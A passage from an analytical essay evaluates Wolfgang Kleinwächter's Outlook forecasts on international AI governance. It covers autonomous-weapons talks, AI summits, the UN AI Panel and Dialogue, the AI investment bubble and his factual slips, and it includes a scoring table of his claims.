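The comparison with nuclear weapons makes the Call forceful, but it is also the weakest part of the reasoning. Kleinwächter writes that leaders in a way heeded the 1955 appeal, because no government has used nuclear weapons in war since Nagasaki. Fear of retaliation explains that restraint at least as well. Limits on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than limits on missiles were, because an army can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous by changing its software, and an inspector might see no difference. The Call does not define meaningful human control or propose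 a way to verify it.

### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 Kleinwächter published *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, which includes a statement he sent to a UN consultation in April. It revises his 2024 position in two ways.

Kleinwächter now wants a definition of AI governance and suggests that the UN AI Panel work on one. He blames the confusion on the lack of an agreed meaning, whereas two years earlier he had blamed new labels. He would keep three elements of the definition of Internet governance, which he had helped to draft: the participation of all stakeholders, a philosophy of "sharing" (including open source and open data), and the treatment of technical and political questions together.

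He also accepts that AI needs rules "much more than Internet Governance". He argues that governments could leave the daily running of the Internet to technical experts without much risk, as ICANN has shown since 2016, but that AI's risks are higher and more political. This undercuts his earlier suggestion of an ICANN for AI, which he does not mention here. Pari Esfandiari, commenting under the essay, understood him to mean that AI governance "cannot simply replicate Internet governance."

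His other reason for treating AI differently is that an AI system can make its own decisions. He gives the example of a weapon that recognises a face and decides to kill. By contrast, there was always an institution behind the Internet's servers and registries, even when it automated some of the work.

Kleinwächter still wants everyone involved in governing AI, but he does not say who should write the new rules or enforce them. His one concrete proposal is that the IGF's advisory group and the UN AI Panel each appoint a liaison to the other. This would help them avoid duplicate work but would not restrain any AI developer.

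### Control outside the battlefield

The Outlooks barely discuss alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. They do not explain how anyone tests an advanced model for dangerous abilities or deception, or what should happen if a model fails. They mention loss of control outside warfare only in passing. In the 2025 Outlook, Kleinwächter listed keeping the "AI revolution" under human control as a task for the WSIS review. He also quoted Yann LeCun's statement to the Security Council that there was no evidence of existential risk from current AI, but did not say whether he agreed.

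This is a serious gap in essays that rank AI so highly. In July 2026 the UN AI Panel warned in its first report that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations.

The 2026 comparison essay comes closest to addressing how to govern AI. Kleinwächter cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who compared AI to a knife that can make other knives beyond human control. He also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that a car without brakes is in trouble on a hill, and one without a steering wheel is in even more trouble. Kleinwächter concludes that AI, like cars, needs regulation. But regulators can require brakes and steering wheels because engineers know how to build them and inspectors know how to test them. Methods for steering advanced AI are still unreliable, so requiring control would not be enough to achieve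 it.

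## How did the forecasts about AI fare?

Kleinwächter was usually right about how governments would behave but less reliable about timing. His boldest forecast about AI, that the investment bubble would probably burst in 2026, had not come true by early December.

The scoring covers only claims that could have turned out false. It excludes statements such as "We will probably have both", Kleinwächter's answer at the end of the 2025 Outlook to the question of whether cooperation or digital wars would prevail. Each remaining claim is rated as borne out, late, wrong or still open. The table below also lists, without scores, a few passages that name specific developments but are too hedged to rate. Kleinwächter's reports for DENIC are the fullest record of many outcomes, but he is not an independent judge of his own forecasts, so other sources take precedence where they exist.

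### Was AI the top issue of 2025?

In the 2025 Outlook Kleinwächter wrote that AI would be the year's top issue, but he did not say by what measure. His quarterly reports list the topics that dominated the Internet governance debate, and AI never comes first:

- DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2025* (2025): the IGF, WSIS+20, AI
- DENIC's *Developments in the Internet governance environment April to June 2025* (2025): the IGF, WSIS+20, AI
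- DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment from July to September 2025* (2025): WSIS+20, AI
- DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*: WSIS+20, AI

He did not say he had ranked these topics by importance, and a report on Internet governance would naturally start with the WSIS review in the year it took place. But if "top" means the subject that kept the Internet governance community busiest, the forecast was wrong.

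The forecast looks better if "top" refers to heads of government. Macron and Modi attended the Paris AI summit in February, the leaders of the BRICS countries issued a statement on AI in July, and later that month the United States and China published rival AI strategies three days apart. The WSIS review, by contrast, was mainly work for ambassadors and ministers. Kleinwächter probably had high politics in mind, since most entries in his AI calendar for 2025 were summits and other political meetings. But the forecast needs too much interpretation to count as a success.

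The 2023 Outlook predicted that cybersecurity would remain the number one issue for digital diplomacy. That forecast is just as vague, and it looks worse in hindsight because so many governments took up AI that year.

### A late treaty and a missing one

Kleinwächter reported in January 2023 that the Council of Europe planned to present a convention on AI by the end of the year. Its negotiators published working drafts during 2023, which could loosely count as meeting that plan, but a year after his report Kleinwächter still described the Council as working on the text. The Council adopted the convention in May 2024. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) calls it the first international treaty on AI.

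In the same essay, he made a more ambitious forecast about autonomous weapons. He argued that the war in Ukraine would speed up their development and that countries that make and sell drones would not accept binding limits. No treaty sets such limits. American policy has also moved in the direction he expected. By his account, the United States was not one of the five countries that opposed a UN resolution on these weapons in 2023, but it was one of the six that opposed another in 2025.

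He exaggerated when he wrote that the talks on autonomous weapons were "collapsing". In March 2025 the expert group in Geneva had agreed on text for three of the five parts of a possible agreement, which DENIC describes as the first progress in years. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write them.

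The governments did not decide whether to make the rules legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Kleinwächter's forecast has therefore held for nearly four years, though the new talks could still prove it wrong.

### The summits and the UN bodies

The 2024 Outlook correctly placed the second AI summit in Seoul but expected it in autumn 2024. The Seoul Declaration is dated 21 May 2024, so the meeting took place less than two weeks before the AI for Good summit, which Kleinwächter had thought it might duplicate.

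The sceptics he cited about the New Delhi summit were largely right, though he had not said outright that he agreed with them. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026), 91 governments endorsed a declaration with seven very general principles and no specific commitments. More concrete texts had far fewer supporters. One on shared tools for trustworthy AI had 19 signatories, not including the United States or China. CircleID's *Featured Blogs* lists an essay on the summit, *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India*, with the phrase "a weak declaration" in its summary.

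The summits have lasted longer than his remark about a stalled process had suggested. In Paris, 61 governments signed the final statement, and in New Delhi the United States signed too. Governments found the declarations easier to sign as the texts required less of them. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, as its ambassador confirmed in a speech published in *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider, 2026). Abu Dhabi is due to follow in 2028.

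Kleinwächter's forecast about the UN was more accurate. He wrote in January 2025 that the UN would settle the terms for its AI Panel and AI Dialogue by the summer, and the General Assembly did so in late August. The negotiators began with a plan for 20 experts and a separate advisory committee of 40, and ended with a single panel of 40.

A year later he expected the first Dialogue to take place in Geneva in July 2026. It took place on 6 and 7 July, according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.

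The Panel was behind schedule when Kleinwächter wrote, but the General Assembly appointed its members in February. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), the Panel published its first report on 1 July, just in time for the Dialogue. The 50-page report covers seven areas, including research, the economy and human rights. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) welcomed the Dialogue as a rare opportunity while other forums for cooperation were shrinking.

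### Washington, Brussels and Beijing

In January 2025 Kleinwächter wrote that Trump's return "could lead to" new confrontations with the EU, disputes in the G7, "ignorance of what happens in the UN" and deeper conflicts with China. Because he wrote "could", no outcome would have made the forecast false, but most of what he described happened. Trump threatened countermeasures against European digital rules within weeks of taking office. Wyckoff (2026) found in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China wanted to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

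The part about the UN was inaccurate, because American diplomats actively opposed its work, which was harder for UN officials to work around than neglect would have been. In April 2025 they cast the only vote against a yearly WSIS resolution that had previously passed by consensus. In February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against the members of the AI Panel. The United States has also proposed prohibiting ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID.

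The 2026 Outlook describes governments as putting "my country first" in AI, and they continued to do so. China's new five-year plan aims for world leadership in AI by 2030, and Russia concentrated on military uses. The forecast was safe, since the trend was already under way. It also leaves out cooperation among selected countries, an option between acting alone and working through the UN. One example is Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure.

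In 2024 Kleinwächter doubted that other countries would copy the EU's AI law, but he hedged too much to score ("this remains to be seen"). In 2026 he predicted a weaker "Brussels Effect". The EU has since weakened its own example with an amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). But South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, is like the EU's in placing stricter duties on systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Other countries took years to copy the EU's data protection law, so it is too early to judge his 2026 forecast.

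### Did the AI bubble burst?

Kleinwächter thought the AI bubble would "probably" burst in 2026, but he did not define a burst. He compared it with the dot-com crash, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value in two and a half years. The comparison suggests that the bubble will have burst if the share prices of leading AI companies fall steeply and stay down, and companies and investors cut their spending on AI.

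The cut in spending did not happen. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to $740 billion between them in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They had spent about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this money goes into AI, but building data centres accounts for much of the increase. By this definition, the bubble had not burst by 5 December, and the companies would have to cut their spending within weeks for the forecast to come true.

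There may still be a bubble. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. They would be vulnerable if AI earned less than they expect. But a crash in 2027 would not make a forecast about 2026 correct. Kleinwächter's "probably" also allowed for the possibility of being wrong, and one wrong forecast is little evidence about a forecaster's judgment. The larger problem is that he gave no reason for expecting the bubble to burst in 2026.

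### Three forecasts on other subjects

His forecasts outside AI show a similar mix. In January 2024 he wrote that governments would adopt the Global Digital Compact on 23 September if everything went smoothly. They adopted it on 22 September.

A year later he thought that renewing the IGF "should not be a big problem". Governments went further and made the forum permanent, but the talks on the document containing this decision nearly failed. Governments objected to 55 of its 127 paragraphs, two late drafts did not win agreement, and DENIC reports that a compromise emerged only on the final night. Under the compromise, governments could state their objections in the plenary in return for not asking for a vote.

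He also expected governments to sign the UN cybercrime treaty in Hanoi in the first quarter of 2025. The date moved to the summer and then the autumn. They signed it in October, according to Digital Watch's *October 2025 in retrospect* (2025).

### Which kinds of claim did well?

| Outlook | Claim | Outcome | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Council of Europe tables AI convention by end of 2023 | Late: adopted in 2024 | DENIC |
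| 2023 | War makes a binding ban on autonomous weapons unlikely | Borne out so far | The Science Diplomat |
| 2024 | Next AI summit in Seoul in autumn 2024 | Wrong: held in May | Seoul Declaration |
| 2025 | UN settles terms for AI Panel and Dialogue by summer | Borne out | DENIC |
| 2026 | AI bubble probably bursts | Still open, very unlikely | Fortune |
| 2026 | First UN AI Dialogue in Geneva in July | Borne out | UN Ukraine, EEAS |
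| 2026 | Governments put national approaches to AI first | Borne out | DENIC |
| 2026 | EU rules no longer spread as they did | Still open | The National Law Review |
| 2025 | AI is the top issue | Not scored: no measure given | DENIC |
| 2025 | Trump's return could bring conflict with the EU and China and neglect of the UN | Not scored: hedged, mostly fits | Wyckoff, CircleID |
| 2026 | New Delhi may not get beyond "nice words" | Not scored: others' view, largely fits | DENIC, CircleID |
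| 2024 | Global Digital Compact adopted in September 2024 (not about AI) | Borne out | CircleID |
| 2025 | IGF renewal is no big problem (not about AI) | Right result, but not easy | DENIC |
| 2025 | Cybercrime treaty signed in first quarter (not about AI) | Late: October | Digital Watch |

Four of the eight scored claims about AI came true, but eight claims are too few to establish a success rate. Kleinwächter did best when predicting what powerful governments would refuse to do. He has watched them defend the same positions for years, and predicting that they will keep disagreeing is usually safe. Two of his hedged claims were also about such disagreements, and he would have a better record if he had made them without hedging.

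Kleinwächter's predicted dates were right when negotiators had to finish before a larger event. The Global Digital Compact had to be ready for a UN summit, and the terms of the AI bodies had to be settled before a launch in New York that September. The Council of Europe had no such event at the end of 2023, and Vietnam could postpone a signing ceremony. The date of the UN AI Dialogue was the easiest to predict because the UN had already set the week.

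### Factual slips

The Outlooks also contain errors about events that had already happened:

- The 2026 essay's wrong date for the start of the Bletchley process, 2022, also appears in the DENIC report for late 2025, along with several of the same sentences, so Kleinwächter probably copied it from one text to the other. The previous Outlook had the right year.
- The 2026 essay also puts the dot-com crash in 1999, but the Nasdaq did not peak until March 2000.
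- It calls the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea "Non-Nuclear-Weapon States", the opposite of what he must have meant.
- The 2024 essay places the IGF in Riyadh in December 2023, a year too early.
- The 2025 essay has the cybercrime treaty entering into force 30 days after the fortieth ratification. The correct figure, 90 days, is in the 2026 essay.

The DENIC reports need similar care because they differ on some facts. One gives 35,000 participants and the date 12 February for the New Delhi summit. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in February 2026* (2026) gives more than 100,000 participants and the dates 18 and 19 February. Those dates fit better with the Swiss ambassador's speech there on 20 February. The reports also differ on whether Ukraine abstained or voted against the members of the UN AI Panel. The report that records a vote against has a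 footnote linking to a Ukrainian statement that explains the abstention.

None of these errors changes a result in the table. The wrong date for Bletchley is the most misleading, because it suggests that governments started the AI summits before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

### What no Outlook anticipated

In January 2026 Kleinwächter described the American government as rejecting rules for AI. Five months later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the new arrangements as licensing in practice, although an executive order earlier in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

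On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments, with Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI.) Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

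Nobody could have expected Kleinwächter to foresee these particular steps. As with ChatGPT in 2023, he also had little chance of predicting anything similar from the calendar of international meetings, because these were dealings between one government and its own companies.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was closer to Kleinwächter's concerns. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI in weapons beyond human control or for unwarranted surveillance of Americans. Defence Secretary Hegseth cancelled its contracts and declared the company a security risk. Kleinwächter covered the case in detail in his spring report for DENIC and asked whether companies or governments should control AI in national security. In the Outlooks he had looked for limits on autonomous weapons mainly in negotiations between states, but Anthropic was trying to set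 them by contract.
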